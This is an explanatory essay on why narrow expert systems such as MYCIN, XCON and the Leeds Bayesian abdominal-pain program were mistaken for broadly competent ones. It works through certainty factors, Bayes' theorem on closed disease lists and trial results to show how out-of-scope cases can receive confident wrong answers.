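# Why narrow expert systems fail when users expect broad, human-like competence

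## What expert systems were and what they were built to do

An expert system is a computer program that applies specialist knowledge, usually encoded as if-then rules, to one kind of problem. Researchers built the first ones in university laboratories, especially at Stanford, during the 1960s and 1970s. In the 1980s, companies adopted them for jobs such as checking computer orders, assessing insurance risks and interpreting measurements from oil wells.

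Some of these programs did as well as human specialists at their own task, but observers can easily infer too much from that. Performance here means how well a system does on a stated task under stated conditions. Competence means the wider set of abilities that an observer infers from a performance. A program's scope is the set of cases its builders meant it to handle. Expert systems combined high performance with a small scope by design.

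### Rules and the engine that applies them

The two main parts of an expert system are a knowledge base, which stores facts and rules about a subject, and an inference engine, a general procedure that applies those rules to a case. Bruce Buchanan, in *Expert Systems*, a survey for NASA, calls the separation of the two the main organising principle of such programs. Keeping them separate lets an expert correct or add a rule without anyone having to rewrite the inference engine.

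A typical rule comes from MYCIN, a Stanford program that gave advice on infections. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* translates rule 36 from the program's internal code: if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (strength 0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. This is a rule of thumb, or heuristic. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the Stanford group's book on the program, uses the example of opening a safe: trying every combination is an algorithm that must eventually succeed, while listening for the tumblers to drop is a heuristic that is much faster but may fail. Medicine offers few practical algorithms, so physicians rely on heuristics, and the group set out to write those down.

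Ordinary software contains specialist knowledge too. A payroll program contains a lot of accounting and tax law, but it can use that knowledge only in the one way its programmers fixed in advance. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) points out that a payroll system with an explicit knowledge base could also answer hypothetical questions, such as how two more deductions would change the tax.

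The engine can apply rules in either direction. Suppose one rule is "if A, then B" and another is "if B, then C". In forward chaining, the engine starts from a known fact, A, and deduces B and then C. In backward chaining, it starts from C as a goal, finds that the second rule would establish it, and makes B a subgoal. The first rule would establish B, so the engine then needs A. If no rule can supply A, the program asks the user. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining.

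### One consultation with MYCIN

A group of Stanford physicians and computer scientists began MYCIN in the early 1970s because doctors were prescribing antibiotics badly. The group's book cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti of 340 hospital patients on antimicrobial drugs, in which an expert panel judged 13 percent of the treatments rational and 66 percent clearly irrational. A laboratory usually needs a day or two, sometimes longer, to identify an organism, and a very sick patient cannot wait. MYCIN was built to help the physician decide whether the infection matters, guess which organisms could be causing it, list the drugs likely to work against them, and pick the best for the patient given allergies, kidney function and the site of the infection.

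*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session about a real Stanford patient, a man of 34, though the program played no part in his treatment. The program asked 43 questions, starting with his name, age, sex and race, and the results of any cultures. One culture of spinal fluid was pending, and the smear had shown no organisms. When the user reported headache or similar symptoms and abnormal neurological signs, the program associated the culture with meningitis. It then asked about his chest X-ray, risk factors for tuberculosis, rashes, recent contact with contagious disease and the cell counts in his spinal fluid.

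A MYCIN consultation followed from a single goal, set by rule 92. Roughly, the rule was to determine the best therapy after gathering the available information, trying to deduce which organisms needed treatment, and considering organisms that no culture had revealed. To meet the last condition, the program collected every rule that could conclude something about unseen organisms and tried them in turn. If a rule had an unknown condition, establishing it became a subgoal, which brought in further rules. The program asked the user a question only when the rules could not supply the fact. This search produced the order of the questions, which can look like a clinician's train of thought.

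Question 35 was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the user typed WHY, and the program printed rule 545 in English. Five of the rule's conditions already held: the infection was meningitis, the smear showed no organisms, the infection was bacterial, the patient had not had neurosurgery, and he was more than ten days old. If he had also caught the infection in hospital, there would be evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.5), a type of staphylococcus (0.3) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The user then asked how the program had established that the patient was more than ten days old. The program replied that the answer to question 2 gave his age as 34.

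When a user entered WHY, MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply, and a second WHY moved one step up the chain of goals. When MYCIN asked, in question 39, whether the patient had burns, two WHYs in a row led back to rule 92. These explanations described the program's reasoning accurately, but they could not go beyond the rules because, as Bobrow and colleagues note, MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms.

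The numbers attached to conclusions are certainty factors, which run from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). Van Melle says they rest informally on probability theory but are not conditional probabilities. When a rule has several conditions joined by "and", the engine multiplies the rule's own strength by the lowest certainty among them. The weakest condition in rule 545 seems to have been the bacterial one, at 0.98. The rule's strength for *E. coli* was 0.75, and 0.98 × 0.75 is 0.735; the typescript shows 0.74. When another rule supports the same conclusion, its contribution closes part of the remaining gap to +1, so two positive values *x* and *y* combine to give *x* + *y*(1 − *x*). A second contribution of 0.735 would bring *E. coli* to 0.93, the figure in the typescript after rule 557 had also applied.

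After the user answered yes to question 35, the program listed four organisms for treatment to cover: *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas*, *Klebsiella* and *Diplococcus pneumoniae*, all marked as based on clinical evidence only. The next questions were about allergies, kidney function and weight. For a 70-kilogram man, the program recommended 3.5 grams of ampicillin every four hours and 119 milligrams of gentamicin every eight, with a warning not to mix the two in one intravenous bottle. When the user ruled out ampicillin to see what would happen, it proposed penicillin with gentamicin and rated the two plans as equivalent.

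The transcript is impressive, but the vocabulary behind it was small. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978 (Shortliffe, *Details of the Consultation System*). For meningitis, Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, counts about a dozen types of object (patients, cultures, organisms, drugs and so on) and some 200 attributes, each with between 2 and 100 possible values. The program could record only those values about a patient. If the user did not know an answer, the program ignored the rule that needed it and worked with the facts it had. If too many facts were missing, it warned that it could not reach a reliable conclusion. Within these limits, its advice compared well with that of Stanford's own specialists.

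### Why the builders chose narrow tasks

Much of the earlier work in artificial intelligence focused on general problem-solving methods, which could be demonstrated on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg, but were harder to apply to practical problems. DENDRAL, which Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started in the mid-1960s, turned the Stanford group toward specialist knowledge. It inferred the structure of an unknown organic molecule from the fragments that a mass spectrometer recorded, which required highly specialised knowledge of chemistry. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes DENDRAL as the first AI program to emphasise the power of specialised knowledge over generalised methods. MYCIN's developers adopted both this emphasis and DENDRAL's use of rules to record knowledge.

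Some researchers still pursued generality. Bobrow and colleagues describe a "high road" on which a program reasons from the principles of its subject and can put the same knowledge to several uses. Their example is Sophie, which could use the same knowledge to work out how a physical device behaves and to suggest which part had broken. Such programs were slow because they took tiny steps toward solving big problems, and in 1986 they were still research tools. MYCIN belonged to the "middle road", where programs used short chains of reasoning and focused on a single task. Bobrow and colleagues thought this was the best approach then available for most applications.

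Building a knowledge base was also too slow for a system to cover more than a narrow part of a field. The knowledge that separates an expert from a novice is mostly unpublished, so a team had to draw it out of a specialist case by case and then find the errors. Buchanan reports an estimate by Donald Michie, a British researcher, that one knowledge base grew by about two rules a week, including time for corrections, and considers the two years spent building MYCIN comparable.

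Builders also picked problems to suit the method. Buchanan advises finding an expert who is willing to spend the time, and a problem that involves neither a very large number of objects nor an indefinite number of common-sense concepts. A system's lack of common sense would seldom show on a task chosen this way. The builders were open about these limits. Buchanan's list of the characteristics of expert systems in 1981 begins with a narrow domain and includes "little knowledge of own scope and limitations".

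### XCON and the boom

The commercial showpiece was R1, a program that configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which renamed it XCON. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of optional parts, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind, and an order might lack an essential part or combine parts that would not work together. Technical editors worked out each configuration by hand. Three attempts to automate the job with conventional software had failed before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took it on in December 1978. His program read a customer's order, determined what to add or replace, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical VAX-11 computer fitted together.

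In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes how R1 grew. The first version, in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. By September it had about 750, so special situations had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. That autumn six experts checked its output on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. All were easy to fix, and most involved details that human configurers did not work out at all. DEC put the program into regular use in January 1980. Between May and the end of the year, plant staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of the orders. Some reports came from input errors or confusion by the person complaining, but many pointed to real gaps. McDermott attributes these to R1 having met only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Even within a scope that McDermott calls "very narrow", R1's results on 50 test orders were a poor guide to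 its performance on the next few thousand.

DEC continued the project, though it came close to cancelling it more than once. Polit's *R1 and Beyond*, an account from inside the company, puts XCON at 2,500 rules by 1984, and Bobrow and colleagues put it at about 3,500 two years later, after more than 50 person-years of work. Somewhat under 40 percent of the added rules made major refinements to existing functions. About 35 percent dealt with new types of computer, and about 15 percent enlarged the task itself, for instance to include the layout of cabinets on a customer's floor. R1 had at first assumed a room of unlimited length and placed everything in a straight line. By then XCON was configuring over 97 percent of the orders DEC received for VAX-11 systems, faster and more accurately than before. *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a university teaching page, gives second-hand figures of 80,000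 orders by 1986 and savings of $25 million a year.

The 97 percent figure applies to one step in the sale of a computer. Any experienced configurer might also have had views on which processor a customer needed and how much memory, but Carnegie Mellon and DEC had to develop a second program, XSEL, for those decisions.

XCON's success helped start a rush for expert systems. Around 1982, Polit recalls, the popular press discovered artificial intelligence, Japan made it the focus of its Fifth Generation computing project, and American corporations began to want expert systems. Buchanan lists programs that planned the loading of US Army aircraft, judged which requests fell under the exceptions to the Freedom of Information Act, and helped manage apple orchards. IBM, Xerox and Texas Instruments sold "shells", which contained an inference engine but needed the customer to add the knowledge. In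 1988, *The Rise of the Expert Company*, by Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii, devoted sections to IBM, Toyota and the British National Health Service. But according to *AI memories*, a commentator's retrospective on Software Memories, the business never grew very large and the firms that sold the technology did not do especially well.

Some of the excitement came from the name. Bobrow and colleagues write that "expert" was meant to imply both narrow specialisation and competence within that specialty, which often came from the narrow focus. They thought it more useful to ask how well a program did on a specific set of tasks than to argue over whether it deserved the title. Newell's 1984 *Foreword* to the MYCIN book describes a different double meaning. Such a system is expert in an existing human art, and it also serves as the expert people consult. MYCIN fitted both senses, but Newell doubted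 that the label would keep implying both, because people were already applying it to any program with a practical use, a vague connection to AI and some pretension to success.

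## The inference from one good performance to general competence

In 1985, Time's *Computers: How to Clone an Expert* explained expert systems to a general readership. Randall Davis, a professor at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, told the magazine that such a system was the closest thing to cloning a human mind. He also said that if you brought MYCIN a bicycle with a flat tyre, "it would do its best to find you an antibiotic".

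The bicycle was a joke, and nobody seems to have tried it. MYCIN would presumably have started with its usual questions about the patient, and a user who kept answering "unknown" might have got no advice. A later Time article, *Technology: Putting Knowledge to Work*, has a variant in which MYCIN tries to mend a broken window with penicillin. Both versions are funny because any doctor who can treat meningitis can also tell a patient from a bicycle, so nobody would think to check. Somebody does have to check whether a program can make such distinctions, and the cases that matter look much more like patients than a bicycle does.

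### The argument in premises

The assumption behind the joke amounts to a short argument:

1. The program matches experts on task T.
2. People who match experts on T also have a wider competence, C.
3. So the program has C.

Suppose the task T is diagnosing stomach ulcers from symptoms and test results. The general competence C then includes recognising a heart attack that feels like stomach pain, doubting an inconsistent patient history, and referring the patient to someone else.

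The first premise was true of some real programs, including MYCIN, and the second is true of nearly all doctors. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because premise 2 is about people and the program is not a person. Widening premise 2 to cover anything that matches experts on T would make the argument valid, but MYCIN is a counterexample to the wider premise. Another way to make it valid is to add the premise that whatever makes T and C go together in people is also present in the program. The argument depends on this added premise, but people hardly ever state it.

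### Why the abilities go together in people

A doctor who is good at identifying ulcers first had years of general training, with lectures on the whole body and work on wards full of patients with other complaints. According to Bobrow and colleagues, people in any field develop expertise by applying basic knowledge to problems, which builds up new knowledge better suited to those problems. They use this specialised knowledge in common cases and tend to go back to fundamentals only in difficult and unusual ones. Doctors also have a routine for referring patients whose cases reach the limits of their specialist knowledge. Skill with ulcers is therefore good evidence of medical training, which also covers hearts, unreliable patient histories and referrals.

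An observer also knows a good deal about a doctor before hearing any diagnosis. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, points out that we accept any human being as a thinking being on sight, and that conversation only helps us judge the quality of the thought. One good answer from a person therefore adds to much that we can already safely assume about them.

Developers drew a program's rules out of an expert case by case, which captured the results of the expert's training without the training itself. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, discusses a legal example in *Thinking Machines* (1991), the rule that if the plaintiff was negligent in using a product, the theory of contributory negligence applies. A lawyer would have many questions about whether the plaintiff really was negligent. The program only checks whether its store contains a symbol for "negligent"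 attached to this plaintiff, or whether another rule can put one there. It could agree with the lawyer on a hundred cases in a row without containing anything else the lawyer knows about negligence.

Even among people, one good performance usually indicates general competence, but not always. Bobrow and colleagues describe a study of engineers at Xerox who designed the paper-handling parts of copiers. Some produced plausible designs but could not analyse whether those designs met the requirements. Some knew only the standard approaches, while others could argue through the trade-offs. These differences were more apparent on non-standard problems.

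Conditional probability expresses the contrast between people and programs exactly. The probability of C given T, written P(C | T), is the share of those able to do T that can also do C. In the invented figures below, T is matching specialists on ulcers and C is recognising the heart attack.

| Group | Total | Have C | Can do T | Have both | P(C) | P(C \| T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 25 | 20 | 17 | 2.5% | 85% |
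| Diagnostic programs | 200 | 5 | 80 | 2 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In both groups, only 2.5 percent can recognise the heart attack. If you learn that a person is good at ulcers, the chance that they would also recognise the heart attack rises to 85 percent. If you learn the same about a program, the chance stays at 2.5 percent, because in this example builders who write good ulcer rules are no more likely than others to have added rules about hearts. The error is to apply the 85 percent to a program. Real programs may show some connection between the two abilities, since a careful team might do both jobs well, but nothing guarantees that it is nearly as strong as the one in people.

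For programs, the inference from one failure to general incompetence fails too. Of the 975 people in the table who would miss the heart attack, only 3 are good at ulcers, so missing it is a strong reason to doubt a person's skill with ulcers. Of the 195 programs that would miss it, 78 are good at ulcers, which is 40 percent, the same as for programs overall. By this reasoning, the bicycle is no evidence against MYCIN's advice on meningitis. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, told Time that systems like MYCIN were "Potemkin villages", where a small step to the left reveals a facade. That is a fair warning about other cases, but MYCIN really did perform well on its own task.

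The comparison with people also hurt R1, the program that configured DEC's computers. Bobrow and colleagues say it was nearly cancelled more than once because the term "expert system" had encouraged very high expectations while the prototype was still making mistakes. People at DEC had expected R1 to be an expert immediately, which nobody should expect even of a well-trained new employee.

### Brooks on performance, Bundy on intelligence

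In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that when people hear a machine has performed a task, they credit it with the competence they would expect of a person who performed that task. The edited version in MIT Technology Review starts with a case where the inference is sound. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us confident, sensible directions, we conclude that we can also ask her how to pay on the bus. Similarly, if a person tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the caption but could not answer any questions.

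A system can perform a task well and still lack competence closely related to it. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) discusses a program that correctly labelled a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person would immediately recognize a grotesque collage of baby parts for what it was, but Brooks expected that such a collage could fool the program into giving the label "baby", because the program could not use the fact that eyes and feet belong in certain positions.

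Much earlier, as the expert-system boom was ending, Brooks (1988) observed in *AI: great expectations*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, that limited demonstrations tend to raise higher expectations than they justify. The column's oldest example is Edmund Berkeley's 1949 book on "giant brains". Berkeley marvelled at machines that could do 500 multiplications of ten-digit numbers in a second, and went on to imagine automatic stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. Brooks wrote that expert systems had been mildly successful in industry but represented their subjects too simply, so they broke down outside the narrow range their rules covered. He added that they had been frustratingly difficult to broaden.

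In a commentary added 37 years later, Brooks grants that the automatic stenographers and translators Berkeley predicted now exist. They took decades of research, and they run on machines that, by Brooks's estimate, multiply roughly a hundred billion times faster than the computers of 1949. Berkeley's predictions were partly right, but the speed of multiplication in 1949 was poor evidence for them.

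Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, attributes the inference from one good performance to general competence to a mistaken picture of intelligence. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), he objects to treating intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, that machines climb step by step. On such a scale, a program that beats everyone at Go must be very intelligent, and therefore good at other things. Following the philosopher Aaron Sloman, Bundy describes many kinds of intelligence, and an AI system can have a great deal of one and none of another. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion but could not move the pieces on a physical board. Bundy's most relevant example for expert systems is a diagnostic program that recommends the wrong treatment for a disease beyond its abilities. He wants designers to build in warnings against such use.

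Human abilities also have many dimensions, yet they tend to go together, so having many dimensions does not by itself explain the error. Bundy's conclusion also depends on engineers having built each of these systems for one kind of task, without the shared upbringing and schooling that connect a person's abilities.

Brooks in 2017 and Bundy were writing before today's general-purpose models. A current model that captions the Frisbee photograph can also answer the questions about it, so their descriptions of AI as uniformly narrow are out of date. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks later turned the diagnosis into a law about how observers judge any AI system. He applied it to language models and made the much stronger claim that they cannot reason at all, which does not hold for later models. The original point about narrow programs does not depend on that claim,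 and it describes the expert systems of the 1980s well.

It is harder to say how common the error was. Bundy's 2016 manuscript says that "many people" have unrealistic expectations about the scope of AI systems, but the printed article says that "some people may", and neither gives a count. Later experiments support the general tendency. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), people who had seen one answer predicted another person's performance more reliably than a language model's.

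### Fluent text, blind reliance and sales talk

This inference differs from the ELIZA effect, though the two are easy to confuse. The ELIZA effect is the habit of reading understanding into fluent text, named after a program Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's statements into questions. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit among chatbot users, who take the form of language as evidence that the system understands it. The inference from performance instead starts from correct answers and leads to a belief about what else the system can do. R1 held no conversation, but a manager impressed by its printed diagrams of computer parts could still have expected it to advise on which computer to buy.

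People can infer general competence from one good performance even when they are sure the machine has no mind. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that most people are convinced computers cannot really think, and suspect only an illusion of thought when a computer does something impressive. He regarded this conviction as a prejudice. It might protect people from the ELIZA effect, but someone who firmly holds it may still assume that a program that handles ulcers will handle the next patient with stomach pain.

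Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. It concerns how people use an answer, and it can occur on tasks the program was built to handle. A clerk who approves a faulty configuration for an ordinary VAX order because the computer produced it has relied too much on the program without misjudging its range. Conversely, a doctor might believe a program is competent across all of medicine and still check every recommendation.

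Lack and colleagues argue that treating a system as a kind of mind makes it possible to defer to it, and that people do defer when they also think it knows better than they do. They think this combination increases the risk that users will generalise from competence at a narrow task to broader competence, which they call the "fallacy of composition". Their argument is about chatbots, and they report no experiment of their own on this point. The influence could also run the other way, since believing that a system is broadly competent gives people a reason to defer to it.

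They also give an example of why experience may not correct the error. The owner of an AI-enabled washing machine soon learns how far to trust its predicted finishing time by comparing it with the real one, but learns only about washing. A physician who watched MYCIN handle fifty meningitis cases would similarly have had a good idea of how reliable it was on meningitis, but no information about how it would handle patients whose illness it had no rules for.

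Expert systems were often oversold. Bobrow and colleagues complained that vendors overstated the power of their tools and understated the work of building a useful system, and Winograd found that people often took the field's extravagant claims at face value, even in serious intellectual discussions. But a statement such as "This program diagnoses meningitis as well as a specialist" can be true and still lead listeners to infer broader competence. In 1985–86, a panel at The Computer Museum told visitors that an expert system could offer advice on a particular subject "much as a human expert might". The panel limited the claim to one subject, but a visitor who knew only human experts could easily take the comparison further. Stricter advertising rules would have curbed the vendors' exaggeration but would not have changed the museum's sentence.

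### A calculator, a chess program and a savant

People don't expect a pocket calculator to prove theorems, even though it multiplies better than any mathematician. But they would think a person who could multiply ten-digit numbers instantly was good at mathematics, or at least clever. Lack and colleagues observe that people do not usually treat calculators, maps and clocks as authorities in the way they treat experts, and that trust in such tools depends on their design and calibration. Familiarity with these tools probably explains much of this. When computing machines were new and hardly anyone knew what else they might do, Berkeley saw the same ability to multiply quickly and imagined that they could work as psychiatrists.

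A machine's name also matters. Quoted in a computer magazine article on expert systems, Weizenbaum pointed to petroleum plants covering acres, where a computer ran everything and a visitor might find only two people. The computer did a job that takes years to train a person to do, yet nobody called it an expert system. If performance alone prompted the inference of general competence, these machines should have prompted it as strongly as MYCIN did. But they were not called experts, and they did not present anyone with questions in English.

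The temptation to infer general competence is stronger with chess programs, because people regard chess as a test of intellect. Strong human players can usually explain why a type of move is good and teach it to someone else, and they can cope with a small change in the rules. The programs that Brooks described in 2015 chose moves by searching through enormous numbers of continuations. Their only basis for preferring one move to another was that it led to positions where the opponent had worse options, and they could help a learner only by playing against them. Brooks concluded that they played better than any human but had nowhere near human competence at chess. That competence includes the other abilities that accompany good play in people, and the programs had few of these because they relied on search.

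Premise 2 can fail even for people. Some savants can name the day of the week for almost any date yet have great difficulty with ordinary daily tasks. Inferring general mathematical or practical ability from the calendar feat would be the same mistake as with MYCIN. The inference therefore depends on the performer having acquired the skill in the way people usually do, and being human is only a good sign of that. Savants are rare enough that the inference remains useful for people, but isolated skills were normal among expert systems because their builders aimed for them.

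### Is the inference a reasonable default?

A defender of the users could reply that they did nothing foolish. Nobody can investigate every tool before using it, and the inference works well on strangers, doctors and plumbers. If a company sells a program as an expert, and the program asks sensible questions in a sensible order without stating its scope, the user has every reason to treat it like the experts they already know. On this view, the fault lies with whoever left the scope out. Bobrow and colleagues give this defence some support by noting that the stored knowledge in systems like MYCIN often does not include its own limitations. Even a user who read all the rules might not have found where they stopped applying.

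The defence answers the charge that the user was to blame, but it is a weaker guide to what the user should have believed. A default assumption is only as reliable as the group it is based on, and most of what people knew about computer programs in 1985 suggested that they were narrow tools, such as payroll programs that only did payroll. The word "expert" and the style of the consultation encouraged users to group the program with trained professionals instead, but neither was evidence of how it had acquired its skill. When nobody has stated a program's scope, it is sensible to treat the scope as unknown and ask about it, which takes little effort compared with the harm a wrong treatment can do.

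Bobrow and colleagues accept that critics sometimes blamed expert systems for creating unrealistic expectations, and recommend asking about the "level and range of expertise" of a given program. Level is how well the program does its task, and range is which cases the task includes. You can infer a good deal about a human specialist's range from their level, but with a program someone has to check each separately. XCON, for instance, had a high level of expertise, but its range was limited to configuration.

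The range also tended to leave out the cases where a human expert's wider knowledge counts most. Bobrow and colleagues advised builders to choose fairly routine tasks that came up often enough to provide test cases and would take an expert an hour or two. This was good engineering advice, and a program built on it would do best on the common cases for which experts use their specialised knowledge. It was least likely to have rules for the unusual cases, where experts go back to fundamentals. A buyer who asked only about level would hear about the common cases. To learn the range of a diagnostic program, the buyer would have to ask which diseases it could name and what it would print for a patient with some other disease.

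## How a program with a fixed list of diseases misdiagnoses patients outside it

A program that must choose its diagnosis from a closed list, meaning a fixed set of diseases, will usually diagnose a patient who has an unlisted disease with the listed one that fits best. Such a patient is an out-of-scope case, because none of the program's possible answers is right. Many diagnostic programs of the 1970s and 1980s also attached a probability to each answer, which could be high even for these patients because of how the programs calculated it.

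### Why the probabilities always add up to one

These programs used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability using new evidence. *The Bayesian approach to computer-aided diagnosis* (Bland, 2015) describes the procedure. The builders start with a large set of past patients whose diagnoses they know. The share of these patients who had disease D is its prior probability, P(D), which is how likely D is before anyone looks at the new patient's symptoms. The share of past patients with D who had a particular symptom gives the probability of that symptom in D. Multiplying these shares for everything found in the new patient gives the likelihood, P(S | D), where S is the whole set of findings.

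For each disease on the list, the program multiplies the likelihood by the prior. It then adds up these products and divides each one by the total:

P(Dᵢ | S) = P(S | Dᵢ) P(Dᵢ) / [P(S | D₁) P(D₁) + … + P(S | Dₙ) P(Dₙ)]

The result is the posterior probability, the chance of disease Dᵢ given the findings. The denominator is the sum of the numerators for only the *n* diseases on the list, so their posteriors add up to exactly 1 for every patient. When every listed disease fits badly, the products are all tiny and so is their sum, but one of those products divided by the sum can still be 0.85.

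The calculation is sound if each patient has exactly one of the listed diseases. Leaving a disease off the list amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero, which no symptom can raise.

Unlike the probabilities in a Bayesian program, MYCIN's certainty factors did not have to add up to 1, so MYCIN could finish a consultation with a low score for every organism. It still could not name a disease for which it had no rules. A fixed list guarantees a wrong answer for an unlisted disease, and the division in Bayes' formula can make that answer look confident.

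### A constructed example: the heart attack that looks like an ulcer

Suppose a program can diagnose only three causes of pain in the upper abdomen: duodenal ulcer, gastric ulcer and functional dyspepsia, which is indigestion with no visible cause. A man having a heart attack comes in with upper abdominal pain, nausea and sweating. The patient, the program and all the numbers are invented. The last column shows the result if the builders add heart attack to the list with a prior of 0.01 and multiply the other priors by 0.99 so that they all still sum to 1.

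| Disease | Prior | Likelihood of the findings | Prior × likelihood | Posterior, three diseases | Posterior, heart attack added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duodenal ulcer | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 84.5% | 22.0% |
| Gastric ulcer | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Functional dyspepsia | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Heart attack | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | not listed | 74.0% |

With three diseases on its list, the program gives duodenal ulcer a probability of about 85 percent, although only 2 in 1,000 ulcer patients would have these findings. It ranks ulcer first because the findings are even rarer in the other two diseases. Adding heart attack to the list lowers the probability of ulcer to 22 percent and gives heart attack 74 percent. These figures use a prior of 1 percent for heart attack, but heart attack would be as probable as ulcer even if it caused only about 3 in every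 1,000 such cases.

The three products add up to 0.00071, so about 7 in 10,000 of the patients the program was designed for would have these findings. Such a low number is a clue that something is wrong, but it is lost when the program divides each product by the total. Suppose a second patient has findings that are a hundred times as likely in each disease, occurring in 20 percent of people with duodenal ulcers, 5 percent of those with gastric ulcers and 1 percent of those with functional dyspepsia. The factor of one hundred cancels in the division, so the program again reports duodenal ulcer at 84.5 percent, and a doctor could not tell from the two printouts which patient had the ordinary ulcer and which had the heart attack.

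Printing the total would help only if someone knew what total to expect. If a form records 20 independent findings, each present in half of all ulcer patients, any particular combination occurs in about one ulcer patient in a million. A small total is therefore normal when there are many findings, so a builder would have to compare it with the totals for ordinary patients.

The 85 percent is correct as the chance of a duodenal ulcer given that the patient has one of the three listed conditions. Adding heart attack to the list doesn't change that chance, because the ulcer's 22.0 percent is still 84.5 percent of the three conditions' combined 26.0 percent. But a doctor wants to know the chance that this man has an ulcer, and would naturally read the 85 percent as that.

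The usual shortcut for calculating likelihoods, multiplying the shares for separate symptoms, can exaggerate the confidence further. It assumes that the symptoms are independent within each disease. Bland calls this most unlikely to be true in practice, though some programs worked quite well with it. Suppose two diseases start out equally likely, and two symptoms that always occur together are each four times as common in the first disease. The second symptom adds no evidence, so the probability of the first disease should rise only to 80 percent. The program counts both symptoms, gets odds of 16 to 1, and reports 94 percent.

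### The Leeds trial

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built the best-documented program of this kind to help with acute abdominal pain. *Computer-aided Diagnosis* (Horrocks, McCann and colleagues, 1972) describes the equipment, a KDF9 computer linked to a terminal in a busy clinical department. The program's knowledge base held frequencies from past patients rather than rules from experts, which MYCIN used. Its list had seven entries: appendicitis, diverticular disease, perforated peptic ulcer, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), small-bowel obstruction, pancreatitis and "non-specific abdominal pain".

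From January to December 1971, the group tested the program on 304 emergency patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds. All had been in pain for less than a week, could give a medical history, and eventually received a diagnosis, usually at an operation. The registrar, a doctor in the middle of specialist training, recorded the findings on first seeing the patient, and the group entered them into the computer. The clinical team did not see the result. The most senior doctors had a slight advantage in the comparison because they often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

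The program's first choice was right for 279 patients (91.8 percent), compared with 242 (79.6 percent) for the most senior clinician on each case. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis and all seven perforated ulcers. The group estimated that following it blindly would have led to six unnecessary operations, while the surgeons had performed more than twenty. The surgeons had also watched six patients with appendicitis for over eight hours before deciding to operate, and the program would not have delayed surgery for any patient with the condition.

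Eight patients who needed urgent surgery had conditions that were not on the list, including bleeding ovarian cysts, a perforated bowel cancer and a ruptured haematoma of the spleen (a collection of blood under its outer covering). The program could not have diagnosed any of them correctly, but an unlisted disease could not stop it from giving an answer. The group counted all eight as failures. It also counted two patients for whom the program gave no answer because the clinicians could not agree on what to enter. The group described the program as having "failed safe" in these two cases.

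Leaving out all ten patients would have raised the program's accuracy to 279 out of 294, or 94.9 percent. The group reported this figure but called it unrealistic, because in routine practice nobody can be sure that every admitted patient has one of the listed diseases. A doctor who knew that a patient had one of the seven would already have narrowed the diagnosis. The group therefore preferred 91.8 percent as the measure of the program's accuracy on a ward.

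The results table places the eight unlisted patients under the program's own headings. The group also reported that the program was right 136 of the 137 times it chose non-specific pain. If that count includes every patient in the trial, the program put at most one of the eight in this reassuring category and wrongly diagnosed most of them with a specific disease. Any of these answers could have been a silent failure, a wrong answer with no sign that the case may be out of scope. The tables show the program's first choice for each patient but not its probability, so readers cannot tell from them how confident these mistakes looked.

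The senior clinicians correctly diagnosed only one of these eight patients, even though they could name any disease or answer "unknown". The closed list therefore put the program at most one correct answer behind them. The program's whole advantage came from the other 296 patients, who had diseases on its list. It diagnosed 94.3 percent of them correctly, compared with 81.4 percent for the senior clinicians.

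Only 2.6 percent of the patients fell outside the list, for two reasons. The group had chosen acute abdominal pain partly because a few diseases account for nearly all of it. The list also included non-specific pain, which covered half of all the patients. This category was for patients in whom no cause had been found, but the group also used it for a few people with conditions that needed no surgery, such as urinary infections. A diagnosis could therefore count as correct for a patient with an unlisted disease if the disease was mild. The eight failures were the remaining patients with unlisted diseases.

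People had also screened the patients before the program received any data. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, studied 1,537 patients who came to the same hospital's emergency department. They excluded 341 (22 percent) because the pain had lasted more than a week, was incidental to some other identifiable condition, or had gone by the time of the visit, which left 1,196 for the Bayesian program. Any accuracy figure for these patients depends on that screening as well as the program.

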